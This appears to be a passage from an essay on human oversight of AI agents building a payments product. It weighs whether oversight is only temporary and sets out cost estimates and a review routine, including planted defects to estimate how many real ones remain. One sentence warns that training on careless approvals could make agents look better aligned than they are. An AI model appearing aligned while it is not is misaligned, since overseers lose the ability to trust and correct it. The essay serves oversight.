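A second objection is that people will only need to oversee AI systems temporarily. As developers get better at making these systems do what people want, there will be fewer mistakes to catch, and people can stop checking for them.

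The arithmetic partly supports this. In the earlier example, reading a prompt costs $0.83 and the director catches half of the harmful ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, reading them is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than about $1,660. If agents improve until one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to about $166,000, and reading more than a very few prompts would waste the director's time.

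That conclusion depends on someone checking that the rate has fallen, and rare failures are harder to catch. Training on careless approvals could also make agents look better aligned than they are, so Mitchell and colleagues would compare users' approvals with separate measures of how good the oversight was.

Even an agent that only wanted to serve the director would need to know what the director wanted. When a shop can't cover a refund, for example, the company can advance the money or let the customer wait. The shops, their customers and the company's investors would answer differently, and better reasoning by the agent doesn't settle whose answer should count. An aligned agent would ask the director, who would still have to understand the question. Choices like this one would remain even if agents stopped failing. Passi and Singh expect human oversight always to be necessary for a different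 reason, which is that agents will keep failing as they turn goals into plans, but "always" is a strong claim about systems that don't exist yet.

### A better week for the payments product

The director can begin by leaving routine prompts to the automated check and keeping the keys to live accounts away from the agents. If this removes 100 prompts a day, the director gets back the 50 minutes spent answering them.

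The director spends twenty of those minutes on the day's two most important plans, taking ten minutes before opening each one to write down what it must achieve and what would make them reject it. For refunds, the list includes a payment in yen, a payment that times out and a shop with too little money in its account. Because the director writes the list before seeing the agent's plan, the plan can't anchor it. The director can later turn the list into tests that the agents never see.

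The director spends the other 30 minutes testing one finished piece of work, in the morning before they are tired. They pick the mistake that would hurt customers most and try to make it happen, for example by refunding a payment twice.

Everything that moves money or can't be undone goes to a colleague whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and who can hold the release. The colleague reads the director's list and the code before reading the agent's summary. If this takes three hours a week at $100 an hour, it costs about $15,600 a year. Preventing eight losses of $2,000 a year would cover that, although a company that has had one such loss from a bad command might still hesitate.

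The colleague also plants 20 small defects in copies of the agents' work over a month, and makes sure that none reaches customers. If the director finds ten of them, along with six real defects, about six more real defects are probably still in the product, which is a reason to delay the refund page and write more tests. The director could also run three agents instead of five the next month and repeat the test with 20 new defects. An improvement from ten to 14 could easily be luck, but luck would be an unlikely explanation for finding 17.
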